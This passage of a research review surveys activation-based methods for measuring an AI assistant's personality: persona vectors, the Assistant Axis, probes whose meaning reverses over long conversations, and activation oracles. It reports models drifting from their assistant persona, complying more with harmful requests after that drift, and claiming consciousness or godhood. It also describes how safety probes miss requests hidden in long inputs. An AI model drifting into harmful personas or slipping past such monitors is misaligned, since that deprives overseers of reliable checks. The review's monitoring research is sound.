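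Steering also affected the model's words and actions differently. In a game about making amends for an earlier loss, the strongest steering tripled the judge's ratings of altruism but raised the sum offered by only half. In a game about trust, a forgiveness vector made the model sound more forgiving, but the model handed over less money because it began to recommend small, cautious steps towards rebuilding confidence. The judge that rated these replies had also selected the replies used to build the vector. A persona vector built this way may therefore track what a judge rates as forgiving, which doesn't always match how the model acts.

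Successful steering also doesn't guarantee an accurate measurement, because two vectors can both push a model towards a trait and still give quite different readings of the same reply. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built persona vectors from checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo 3 7B. Vectors from the first 0.22% of pretraining could steer the finished assistant, although their cosine similarity to vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. If activations varied equally in all directions, readings from two such vectors would correlate at only about 0.3.

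### Directions for the Big Five

Most persona vectors describe undesirable traits such as sycophancy. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, built linear probes for the Big Five instead, using graded scores rather than two opposite groups. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, with a short explanation for every answer. The answers gave each character five trait scores, and the explanations served as a description. The model then answered ten ordinary questions in keeping with each description while the researchers recorded its activations. For each trait, linear regression found the weights w that best predicted the score:

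trait score = w · a + b

The weights form the direction, and b is a constant. The five directions overlapped little. They also cleanly separated adjectives that describe the high end of each trait from those that describe the low end, though the regression had not included these adjectives. The separation was best in the middle and late layers.

However, the trait scores came from the model's own questionnaire answers, so the linear probes learned to recognise a character that Llama had described as agreeable, which may not behave agreeably. The steering results are another reason for caution. When the model had to choose five of ten statements about itself, steering moved it from introverted choices to extraverted ones. In open answers, Frising and Balcells saw little effect, though they judged this by reading examples rather than by scoring the answers. When the prompt described an extravert,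 steering had no effect even on the choice of statements. The difference between the model's choices and its open answers resembles the earlier finding that assigned personas change what models report about themselves more than what they do.

Geng and colleagues compared a model's trait directions with human judgements from an online quiz, in which 3.4 million volunteers had rated fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". They built a direction in Qwen2.5 7B for each of 385 scales. Across pairs of scales, the similarity between the two directions correlated at 0.77 with how strongly characters' ratings on the two scales tended to rise together. Projecting dialogue from 256 held-out characters onto the directions also gave profiles that agreed with the volunteers' ratings. This is some of the better evidence that trait directions mean roughly what their labels suggest.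 But the model was only reading lines written by screenwriters and novelists, so the directions respond to personality in other people's text as well as in the model's own.

### Reading a trait before the reply exists

A reading would be most useful if it predicted a reply before the model wrote it. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tried to do this for people designing their own chatbots. They projected the activation at the last token of the system prompt onto persona vectors in Llama 3.2 3B and showed users the results as a chart. To check the scores, they had another model write 25 system prompts per trait, asking for five levels of it. The requested level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in the projection for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity; 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement; and 34% for hallucination.

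These percentages show only that the activations reflect the trait requested in the prompt, since nobody compared the projections with the trait in the replies. Karny and colleagues also used the same prompts to choose the layer with the best fit, which makes the fit look somewhat better than it would be on new prompts. They nevertheless treated the scores as the chatbots' true behaviour when they tested how well 80 people could predict it. Shorter prompts also produced larger scores, even when the meaning was the same.

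A test against actual behaviour gave a weaker result. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examined four models that reason in writing before they answer. Classifiers that read the activations at the end of the prompt were 55% to 68% accurate at predicting whether the model would side with a mistaken user, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy had risen by 8 to 18 percentage points by the end of the key passage of reasoning that led to agreement. In such models the tendency to agree seems to develop while they reason, so a reading taken beforehand can miss much of it. An evaluator would do better to read the activations during the reply and use the last few replies to forecast the next one.

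### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector covers one trait, and an evaluator may not know in advance which trait will change. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that shows how far a model has moved overall from its usual persona. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up 275 roles, including consultants, gamers, ghosts and hive minds, and wrote five system prompts for each. The models answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gives 1,200 replies per role. The questions invite different answers from different characters, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. A judge model sorted the replies into those fully in role, those partly in role and those not in role at all. Averaging the activations over the suitable replies gave a vector for each role. The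 researchers got the default in the same way, from the same questions with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". The Assistant Axis is then

axis = default average − average of the fully role-playing vectors

A high projection means the model is writing much as it does by default, and a low projection means it is writing more like the average role.

Any two groups of replies would give some difference, so Lu and colleagues checked whether this one reflects a real pattern. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction of variation among the roles ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to reviewers, evaluators and consultants. The default assistant was almost at the professional end. This direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71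 with the Assistant Axis at the middle layer, and the order of the roles along it was nearly the same in every model.

On ordinary chats, all the dimensions of this persona space together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the activations. The rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies.

Steering supported the interpretation. When Qwen was asked where it came from while playing an economist, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When it was steered away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in that direction often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant end made the models much less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character.

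### How the reading moves during a conversation

Lu and colleagues then tracked the model's position along the axis during conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI. For each domain, they invented five users with 20 topics each, giving 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2 played the user, and the model under test had no system prompt. At each turn, they averaged the tested model's activations over the tokens of its reply and projected the result onto the axis.

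The models stayed close to their default throughout coding and writing conversations, but moved well towards the other end in therapy-like and philosophical ones. This happened in all three models with all three simulated users, and nobody had told the models to play a role.

The conversation about the end of a marriage is therapy-like, so its reading will probably fall. This would not show that the assistant had become more agreeable, because the axis measures distance from the default. In Qwen, the traits nearest the far end of the axis include "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic". A fall means that the persona has probably moved, but an evaluator needs persona vectors or a reader to learn how it has changed.

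Lu and colleagues studied what changes a model's position on the axis by using embeddings of about 15,000 user messages to predict the position of the reply that followed. The latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

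If that is right, it suggests that a test question disturbs the reading by becoming the latest message, which the model's position then follows instead of the thirty turns about the marriage. The shifts that Martorell and Bianchi measured after rating questions fit this account. It is harder to say which way a questionnaire item would move the model along the axis, because an item like "Rate how kind you are from 1 to 5" is a small, well-defined task that also asks the model to reflect on itself. Requests for such tasks came before some of the highest readings, and messages that pressed the models to reflect on their own nature came before some of the lowest.

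The evidence for the researchers' conclusion is weaker than the first percentage suggests, because the messages came from all four kinds of conversation. Suppose every coding reply scores between 19 and 21 and every therapy reply between 4 and 6. A message about a broken test would reveal that the subject is coding, which is enough to predict a score near 20 but almost no help in predicting whether the reply will score 19 or 21. The figure would then be high for position and low for change even if the latest message had no special influence. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each message depends on the conversation before it. A better test would send the same message at the end of many different conversations and compare the readings.

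### From a low reading to a harmful answer

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the reading predicts later behaviour. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening exchanges, and recorded each reply's position on the axis. They then continued every exchange with each of 440 harmful requests and counted how often the model complied. The second reply was harmful more often when the first was further from the assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

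The link is moderate, with the first reading accounting for 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers (the squared correlations). Much of the rest depends on which character the model has moved towards. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. Harmful answers were very rare when the first reply was near the assistant end, so a high reading is fairly reassuring, while a low one is mainly a reason to look at the conversation.

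The roles in this test came from system prompts, and the prediction covered only one further turn. A model that has drifted to the same position over thirty turns of an emotional conversation may behave differently. Activation capping provides some evidence that the position itself matters. In this method, software raises the projection to a set minimum whenever it falls lower. Capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability. But because capping changes what the model writes, an evaluator can't use it when measuring an ordinary conversation.

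### Why the model's own replies are the place to read

The recipes above use the average activation over the reply's tokens. Ma and colleagues report that reply tokens give stronger persona signals than prompt tokens. In the first of two small experiments with Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin found a more basic reason to leave out the user's text.

One experiment compared two runs of a conversation from Lu and colleagues in which the model gradually comes to speak as a conscious being. The model was left to drift in the first run, and capping was applied in the second, but only while the model was writing. As expected, the readings on the model's own tokens fell in the first run and stayed near the assistant end of the axis in the second. The readings on the user's tokens were nearly identical in both. During user text, the axis therefore appears to describe the user, whichever persona the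 model has been writing as. Similarly, Sun and Zhang found that a vector for how altruistic the model expects others to be overlapped only partly with the vector for its own altruism. If an evaluator averaged the readings over the whole transcript of the marriage conversation, the user's distress would count as part of the assistant's personality.

If the persona is absent while the model reads the user's message, the model has to restore it for the next reply. Beckmann and Butlin's second experiment tested whether the model retrieves it from the keys and values stored for its earlier replies. In a conversation where the model had already adopted the conscious persona, they shifted those keys and values about 15% towards the assistant end. They edited only the assistant's tokens, in layers 32 to 47, and left the text unchanged. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the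 machine" ten times out of ten without the edit, and a language model every time with it. They also asked 12 other questions ten times each, and a judge scored the answers from 0 (fully the assistant) to 9 (fully the conscious persona). The edit lowered the average score from 5.5 to 2.1.

Both experiments are preliminary and cover only one model and one type of conversation. If the second result holds more generally, readings from past replies should help predict future ones, because the model partly rebuilds its persona from those activations. The result also suggests one way carry-over could happen, since a questionnaire answer left in the thread is another past reply the model can draw on.

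Classifiers that use a model's activations don't always outperform those that use only its text. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared linear probes for sycophancy with a simple classifier that weighed only the words in each reply. Each classifier's score was the probability that it ranked a random sycophantic reply above a random honest one. The word-based classifier scored 0.84 to 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.91 to 0.97 for Gemma 3 12B. The linear probes scored only 0.03 to 0.08 higher for Llama and 0.01 to 0.03 higher for Gemma. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, classifiers that used activations scored about 15 percentage points higher than text-based ones for a Llama model but about 9 points lower for Falcon-H1R.

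When activations are used to measure a personality state, it is fine for the result to follow the wording of the conversation. But someone who reads the transcript carefully might then learn as much without access to the model. Activations are most useful when reading the transcripts would be too slow or expensive, for example when a developer wants to check every reply in millions of conversations.

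### Users, topics and languages

*White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* shows that personality readings depend strongly on the user's style. The researchers ran 2,940 simulated conversations between Gemma 2 27B and users with contrasting styles, such as ironic and diplomatic. They projected the model's activations onto the main dimensions of variation among personality traits. The model took on the user's style without being told to. Average readings for opposite styles differed by 3.4 to 6.4 standard deviations. Even at 3.4, two bell-shaped distributions would overlap by less than a tenth. The difference was statistically significant for 54% to 94% of conversation topics, depending on the comparison. Simulated users probably stay ironic more consistently than real ones, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

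Even when the users had no assigned style, topic category explained 53% to 64% of the variation in the readings. Creative writing and politics, for example, fell at opposite ends of a dimension from agreeable to antagonistic. Features of the text and a separate judge model both indicated that the shifts in the readings corresponded to visible differences in the replies.

A change in the activations between turn 10 and turn 30 can therefore mean that the user has changed the subject. As with observer ratings, sending the same message in copies of the conversation taken at both turns helps show whether the model itself has changed.

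The Assistant Axis also varies with the language of the conversation. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. Two independent versions of the English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.97. The similarity between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Two versions of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.89 with each other, so noise explains only a small part of the difference.

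Yoo and colleagues also projected the model's default replies in each language onto the English axis. In all 30 other languages, the default fell below the minimum that Lu and colleagues' method sets for English. If a user switched from English to Swahili mid-conversation, the assistant could therefore appear to leave its persona when it had only changed languages. The drop might still matter, because safety training tends to work less well in languages like Swahili. But the evaluator needs a separate baseline for each language to tell drift from an ordinary difference between languages.

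### Who can take these readings

All of these methods require access to the model's internals, which anyone with suitable hardware can get if the model's weights are published. Beckmann and Butlin note that running a saved transcript through the same model again recreates almost exactly the same activations, so an evaluator can take the reading from a copy of the model days later, without affecting the user's conversation.

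Building the directions takes fairly little computation. Ma and colleagues needed about two hours on consumer graphics cards to measure all five traits in one of their small models. Yoo and colleagues used only 30 of the 275 roles and 50 of the 240 questions, and their English axis still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original.

Companies that sell access to closed models usually provide the text of the replies and sometimes token probabilities, but not activations. An outside evaluator could run a transcript from a closed model through an open one, but the readings would show how the open model represents the text, not the state of the model that wrote it. For the assistants most people use, only the developers can read the activations, so outsiders depend on what developers publish.

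## Whether activation readings keep their meaning as a conversation grows

Researchers usually fit a linear probe to short exchanges, often a single question and its answer. An evaluator may then apply it thirty turns into a dialogue, where the probe's direction may no longer represent the same trait. If the agreeableness reading rises during the marriage conversation, the assistant may have become more agreeable, the model may have begun to represent agreeableness differently, or the reading may reflect the subject of the conversation or the character of someone else in it.

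### Three explanations for the same rise

A simple equation separates these possibilities:

r = a + b · S + c

Suppose a reading is r = a + bS + c, where S is the personality state, a and b convert that state into a reading, and c is whatever the topic and the other characters add. If a = 2, b = 0.5 and c = 0 in short exchanges, a model with an agreeableness of 6 gives a reading of 5. At turn 30 the reading is 6. Agreeableness may have risen to 8, or it may still be 6 while b has risen to about 0.67, meaning the direction has become more sensitive. The model and the direction may also both be unchanged, with talk of divorce raising c to 1. The worst case is a negative b, because the reading would then rise as the model became less agreeable.

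The evaluator can't distinguish these cases from a single reading at turn 30. To estimate b, they need readings at that turn for replies that clearly differ in agreeableness. To estimate c, they need readings for equally agreeable replies on different topics.

### A factuality direction that reversed

The clearest evidence that b can turn negative is about facts rather than traits. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model write yes-or-no questions, then rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer. This made "yes" correct as often as "no", so a linear probe could not succeed by detecting the word "yes". Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. Others were about the topic of a particular conversation,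 such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences).

The researchers presented every question with each answer in turn, as if Gemma had given it, and recorded the activations at the "Yes" or "No" token. Using the generic questions, they fitted a linear probe that predicts whether an answer is factually correct. Its score for answer *a* to question *q* is φ(q, a), and the margin score is

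margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where a⁺ is the correct answer, a⁻ is the wrong one, and the sum runs over the questions. If the correct answers to two questions score 3 and 2 and the wrong ones −2 and −1, the margin is 5 + 3 = 8. If the correct answers later score −1 and 0 and the wrong ones 2 and 1, the margin is −3 − 1 = −4, and the linear probe now rates the wrong answers as more factual. Raising every score by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged, so it is sensitive to changes in b but not to a constant c.

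A short prompt reversed the linear probe's scores, so that it rated wrong answers to new questions above correct ones. In the prompt, the user said it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two example answers followed, one of which placed the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. A direction for ethics, fitted in the same way, also reversed.

The direction may have represented the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data and fitted the direction again, so that it had to separate true answers from false ones whether or not the prompt asked for opposites. They used the new direction in the rest of their main experiments.

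### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

They then replayed two long conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation in which another model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. In both, the margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's subject. The improved direction had therefore reversed too, but only for questions about the subject.

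Gemma's own answers changed in much the same pattern. The table shows the percentage it answered correctly:

| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

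The reversal did not depend on who had written the conversation. When the researchers had Gemma write its own replies in the consciousness conversation, keeping the user's side as similar as possible, the results were much the same. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speakers alternated.

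Fiction had much less effect. When the assistant's earlier reply was a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed it somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations had. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the model is playing, and that the change does not amount to a new belief. They tested only two stories, and neither had the back-and-forth of a dialogue, so role might not explain the entire difference.

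The reversal also seems to depend on model size. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Another limitation is that every measurement required adding a question and an answer to a copy of the conversation. The researchers could not rule out the displacement problem here, since the added text may have shifted the representations.

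Steering was also unreliable. The direction for this test was fitted at the token before the answer. In an empty chat, steering along it made Gemma more likely to say yes. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made Gemma less likely to say yes to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it worked roughly as it had in the empty chat. So an evaluator who confirms a persona vector by steering in short chats can't assume that it has the same effect at turn 30.

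### A direction for what the current persona prefers

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found another reversal that is easier to explain. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which task to do from many pairs, and used the choices to calculate how strongly each model preferred each task. A linear probe fitted to the activations predicted these preferences on new tasks with correlations of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

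The researchers then paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics and supplied replies that carried them out. With Gemma's default persona, readings were 4.52 points lower for the harmful tasks than for the harmless ones. With a prompt for an evil persona, they were 1.15 points higher. For comparison, the researchers fitted a linear probe to a separate model's embeddings of the same text. That probe's readings were lower for the harmful tasks under both personas, by 3.23 and 1.01 points. The text alone therefore doesn't explain the reversal, though it may explain part of the shift.

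Labelled "what the current persona prefers", this direction kept its meaning while the preferences changed. Its meaning would seem to have reversed if an evaluator had labelled it "harmlessness". The direction also partly worked for personas it had not been fitted to. The linear probe fitted to the default assistant predicted the evil persona's preferences with a correlation of 0.24, even though the two personas' preferences had a correlation of −0.15.

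Similarly, the factuality direction may always have represented what the current character would assert. Such a direction would be a poor lie detector, but it is useful for measuring a personality state, because that state concerns what the character will write next.

This sharing between personas has limits. In Qwen, a linear probe fitted to the default assistant had almost no success on a sadistic persona created by fine-tuning, and a probe fitted to the sadistic persona did equally badly on the assistant.

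### Whose emotion a reading describes

It can be unclear which character a reading from an emotion direction is about. Sofroniew and colleagues found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories in which characters felt each one. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) summarises their finding that the model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. The directions for the current speaker overlap with those from third-person stories.

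A sadness direction built from stories should therefore respond to a sad character in a novel, to a sad user while the model reads their message, and to the assistant while it writes as someone sad. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) found similar directions in a version of Gemma 2 27B that had never been trained to be an assistant, which also suggests that they describe characters in general. In the marriage conversation, a high sadness reading could describe the user or the absent spouse rather than the assistant. Taking readings only on the tokens of the assistant's replies helps, but those replies also discuss other people's feelings.

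*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, a 2026 paper on the same directions, argues that they may represent the kind of situation the model is in, rather than anything about a character. People happen to describe these situations in emotional terms. A divorce could then raise the sadness reading even if everyone in the conversation was relieved. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that details of the story settings may have affected their directions.

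### From facts to personality traits

These experiments show that a direction fitted in one context can reverse in another. This happened for factuality and preferences in long or role-played contexts, and for ethics on opposite day. Agreeableness or conscientiousness may behave the same way, but that is still conjecture.

Agreeable replies suit the default assistant and disagreeable ones usually don't, so a persona vector for agreeableness may partly represent what suits the current persona. If a conversation turned the assistant into a character who valued bluntness, that part of the vector could reverse, as the preference direction did.

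Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, provide some evidence on directions closer to traits. They told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and rebuilt 33 directions, such as good–bad and soft–hard, under each instruction. Some directions changed a great deal in how they related to each other. With no system prompt, how "liberal" a word was barely correlated with how "good" it was (0.02). Under the liberal persona, that correlation rose to 0.75. Under the conservative persona, "good" instead went with "conservative", with a correlation of 0.79. Kind–cruel stayed close to good–bad under both personas, which is reassuring for measuring agreeableness. But "hard" was associated with "good" only under the conservative persona, so a direction for toughness might be less stable.

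Other results suggest that role-play often changes little inside the model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B as it played 15 historical characters, including Darwin. The paper compared false statements the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether, with other false statements on the same topics. The model adopted the characters convincingly, but the statements they would have believed scored close to the other false ones on a truth direction. Even after fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, their scores rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

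One possible reason for the disagreement with Lampinen and colleagues is the subject matter. Gemma was already less sure about consciousness and chakras than about general facts, whereas the ether is a settled question. If readings shift most easily on uncertain matters, personality readings could be vulnerable, since there is no settled answer to how blunt an assistant should be with someone who is getting divorced.

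### A persona that disappears from behind the conversation

A reading can also mislead because the persona has changed for a reason the transcript doesn't show. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates such a case in "Paul", a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The agent received regular automated messages, called heartbeats, telling it to check whether anything needed doing. After several of these, it answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as someone else.

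Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetitive messages had made the model lose the persona, but could not reproduce the failure in 46 attempts with the persona in the system prompt. The cause was a software fault that dropped Paul's description from the system prompt when a session resumed, although the conversation history remained intact.

The main experiment compared 40 sessions that had this fault with 20 in which the description was present on every turn. Each session contained 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before a message from a person. The agent failed in 37 of the 40 faulty sessions, including all ten with a single heartbeat, and in none of the other 20. Failures included treating Paul as a third party and replying with only the standard heartbeat acknowledgement.

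The agent never treated Paul as someone else in the 20 sessions where it lost the description after a conversation with a person that included many details about Paul. Restoring the description brought the persona back in all ten sessions that tested this.

The most relevant result for measurement comes from faulty sessions in which the agent seemed to recover, with normal conversation resuming after the user contradicted it. When asked "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 such agents answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents whose description had been present throughout. Fraile Navarro revised the categories behind these counts after the coders disagreed, but the original categories gave a similar contrast, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17. Both groups got the same question, so the question alone can't explain the difference.

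The study shows that an evaluator who replays a transcript to take readings needs the exact system prompt for every turn. Replaying the conversation with Paul's description still in the system prompt would measure a persona that did not write the later replies. The study covers one model and one software system, and it recorded no activations, so it doesn't show whether a linear probe would have detected the change.

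### Refitting on long conversations

The most direct remedy is to fit the direction on conversations as long as those it will be used on. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built classifiers that read Gemini's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe trained on short inputs missed 14% of these requests in short inputs but 99% in very long ones. Adding long inputs to the training data of a more complex classifier reduced its miss rate on long inputs from 88% to 1%, but training took 22 times as much compute.

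Much of that failure probably came from dilution, since a short request has little effect on an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. A trait reading averaged over one reply doesn't have this problem, so refitting may help it less.

In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model argue for opposite choices over ten rounds. They fitted a linear probe to activations from all the rounds, so the fit covered the same conversation depths where they used the probe. The probe predicted whether a model currently agreed with its partner, but its readings were still erratic within single conversations. They switched between rising and falling at 54% to 71% of the turns, depending on the model and topic. Independent random numbers would switch about 67% of the time. The models' stated choices changed much less often.

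The readings were more informative when averaged over many conversations, and those averages generally followed the rate of agreement. Some of the noise may come from the training data, which left out everything after the model first changed its position. But the result suggests that refitting alone doesn't make a single reading from one conversation trustworthy. The readings are therefore more useful to a developer tracking an assistant's average character over thousands of chats than to an evaluator with a single transcript.

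### Replies written under known instructions

An evaluator can also check the direction at the turn where they want to use it. To check it at turn 30, they make copies of the conversation up to that point and instruct the model to answer the user's next message agreeably in some and disagreeably in others. They then test whether the readings still separate the two kinds of reply. Outside readers should confirm that the replies differ as intended.

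Martorell and Bianchi did a similar check on their linear probes, using only turns 2 to 10. Readings still separated replies written under opposite instructions in all 32 combinations of model and state, and the difference was significant in 31. But the average gap was smaller than at turn 1 for interest (2.4 standard deviations instead of 3.2) and impulsivity (1.9 instead of 2.5). In the equation, b stayed positive but fell by about a quarter for these two states.

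The evaluator can also use the instructed replies to recalibrate the reading, with the same interpolation as Ma and colleagues but with the two extremes measured again at each turn. For example, if the disagreeable replies average 1 and the agreeable ones 5 at turn 1, an ordinary reply that reads 3.8 is 2.8 / 4 = 70% of the way between them. If the averages at turn 30 are 2 and 5, a reply that reads 4.1 is 2.1 / 3 = 70% of the way. The raw reading has risen by 0.3, but its position between the extremes hasn't changed. This correction assumes that the instructed replies are equally extreme at both turns. If the model follows instructions less faithfully after thirty turns, the same percentage no longer represents the same level of agreeableness. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, a 2026 study that showed users trait readings as they chatted,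 acknowledges a related weakness in its validation, which assumes that system prompts written to request different levels of a trait produce those levels.

### Reference items that should not move

The factuality experiments used generic questions as reference items, because a conversation about chakras shouldn't change whether sound travels through a vacuum. For a trait, the reference items could be a fixed set of considerate and curt replies to simple requests, inserted into copies of the conversation at turn 10 and turn 30. A change in their readings would suggest that a, b or c had changed.

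Readings can stay stable on reference items while changing on other questions. In the chakra conversation, the generic questions kept their margin while the margin on questions about chakras reversed. Kozlowski and colleagues found the same pattern with linear probes for truth and morality, which remained accurate on ordinary statements under both political personas. On disputed moral questions, the typical probability the probes gave that a conservative position was acceptable ranged across classifier types from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% under the conservative one. The reference replies should therefore include some about marriage and blame as well as recipes and train times.

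Activation readings can also give false alarms. Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which Gemma criticised its earlier answers. The margin for questions about chakras partly recovered, but the margin for generic questions fell, even though Gemma still answered 95% of the generic questions correctly.

### Controls for topic

To estimate c, an evaluator can compare conversations on the same subject that differ in the trait. For example, the assistant might discuss the same divorce in both, agreeing with the user's account in one and questioning it in the other. If the agreeableness reading rises equally in both, the rise probably comes from the subject. Sturgeon and colleagues matched the false statements by topic for the same reason, so that the vocabulary of Darwin's time could not by itself make a statement look believed.

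*World Properties without World Models*, a 2026 paper on what linear probes detect, repeated part of the emotion research with static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context. Averages of these vectors were enough to identify the emotion in a story, even on new topics and when the writer was not allowed to name the emotion. A linear probe that passes such tests may therefore only be detecting words that tend to occur near "sad".

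The text-only comparison that Gilg and colleagues used also helps here. If a reading from the model's activations changes but one from text embeddings does not, the topic is unlikely to have caused the change. If both change, the evaluator learns less, because a real rise in agreeableness would also show in the wording of the replies.

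## Models trained to describe another model's activations

A persona vector measures one trait, so it can miss changes in others. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations, so an evaluator can ask it open questions, such as what kind of character is speaking. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5.

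### From a saved reply to an answer

An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read, and fine-tuning teaches it to accept activations as part of its input. To use one on the conversation about the marriage, an evaluator would take these steps:

1. Run the transcript through the assistant and save the activations at one middle layer for the tokens of reply 30.
2. Write a separate prompt for the oracle, with one placeholder token for each saved activation, followed by a question such as "What character is speaking?"
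3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Read the oracle's answer.

The addition in step 3 is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder and v is the saved one. Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 10). The result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). A saved activation of (0, 20) would give the same result, because the formula keeps only the direction of v. Doubling an activation would double its projection onto a persona vector, but the oracle would receive the same input as before.

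The evaluator saves the assistant's activations first and then gives the question only to the oracle, so the method causes neither carry-over nor displacement. In a side-channel query, by contrast, a copy of the assistant processes the question. The wording can still affect the oracle's answer, but the evaluator can try many wordings on the same saved activations.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each open-model oracle on about a million examples. In about 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the text just before or after the saved activations. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. The remaining 64,000 were questions about an assistant's system prompt, which might tell it to talk like a pirate or follow some rule. For one question about the assistant's tone, the correct answer is "Formal and professional". Answering such questions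 is close to reading a persona, but the correct answers always came from a written instruction, and an assistant that has drifted over thirty turns has no instruction describing its new character.

### Facts about invented people

The test closest to personality is PersonaQA, which Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Karvonen and colleagues made their own version with 100 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a country of origin and a favourite food. They shuffled the attributes so that a person's name gave no clue to them, and fine-tuned the models on 500 short biographies and interviews per person. They then gave a model only the words "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle about that person's attributes.

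The oracles for the three open models answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Scores were higher on yes-or-no questions, but guessing would get half of those right. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the fine-tuned knowledge was brittle. When questioned directly, the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of the open-ended questions correctly but only about 55% of the yes-or-no ones. The facts may not have been firmly represented in the activations, in which case no method could have read them well.

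A small experiment in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) comes closer to testing a change of character than the favourite food example does. The researchers steered a model weakly along a direction for pirates. Its reply was almost the same as without steering, and a language model that read the text detected no change. The oracle, however, described the model as contemplating the sea and being unusually mischievous. An evaluator would like to detect drift this early, but drift that builds up through a conversation may leave a less obvious trace than a single, uniform direction added from outside.

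### When to believe an answer

An oracle's answers are usually fluent whether or not they are right. Jakkli and colleagues classified 49% of answers about a model's reasoning as vague or generic, for example that the model was uncertain about its calculations. A similarly vague answer about personality would be "The assistant is being supportive", which fits most conversations about a divorce.

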